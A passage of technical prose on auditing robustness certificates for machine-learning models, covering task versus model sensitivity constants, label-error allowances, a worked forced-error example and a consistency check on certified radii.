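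- The distance must be the same for the model and the task, and it should describe changes that an attacker or the environment could really make.
- The estimate of the task must rest on confirmed labels, with an allowance for label errors. The developer must also say which inputs belong to the task, since including all readable digits instead of only cleaned-up ones can greatly reduce the task radius.

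The forced errors provide a further test. Suppose two inputs are 0.1 apart, their labels differ by 0.9, and each label is off by at most 0.05. The correct answers then differ by at least 0.8, so the task constant is at least 8. If the model's constant is at most 2, the ratio is at least 4. The model's answers can differ by at most 0.2, so at least one of them must be wrong by 0.3 or more. If the auditor runs the model and both answers are more accurate than that, the claimed bound or the stated limit on label errors is false. (Rounding changes these numbers very slightly.)

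The auditor can test label certificates without inspecting the code by looking for two correctly classified inputs of different classes whose certified radii add up to more than the distance between them. Such a pair proves that the certifier or the network's arithmetic is faulty.

The opposite claim, that a model is no more robust than its task allows, is harder to check. The auditor would need a lower bound on the task radius, which examples alone cannot provide, yet Mangal's guarantee of accuracy under attack depends on it.
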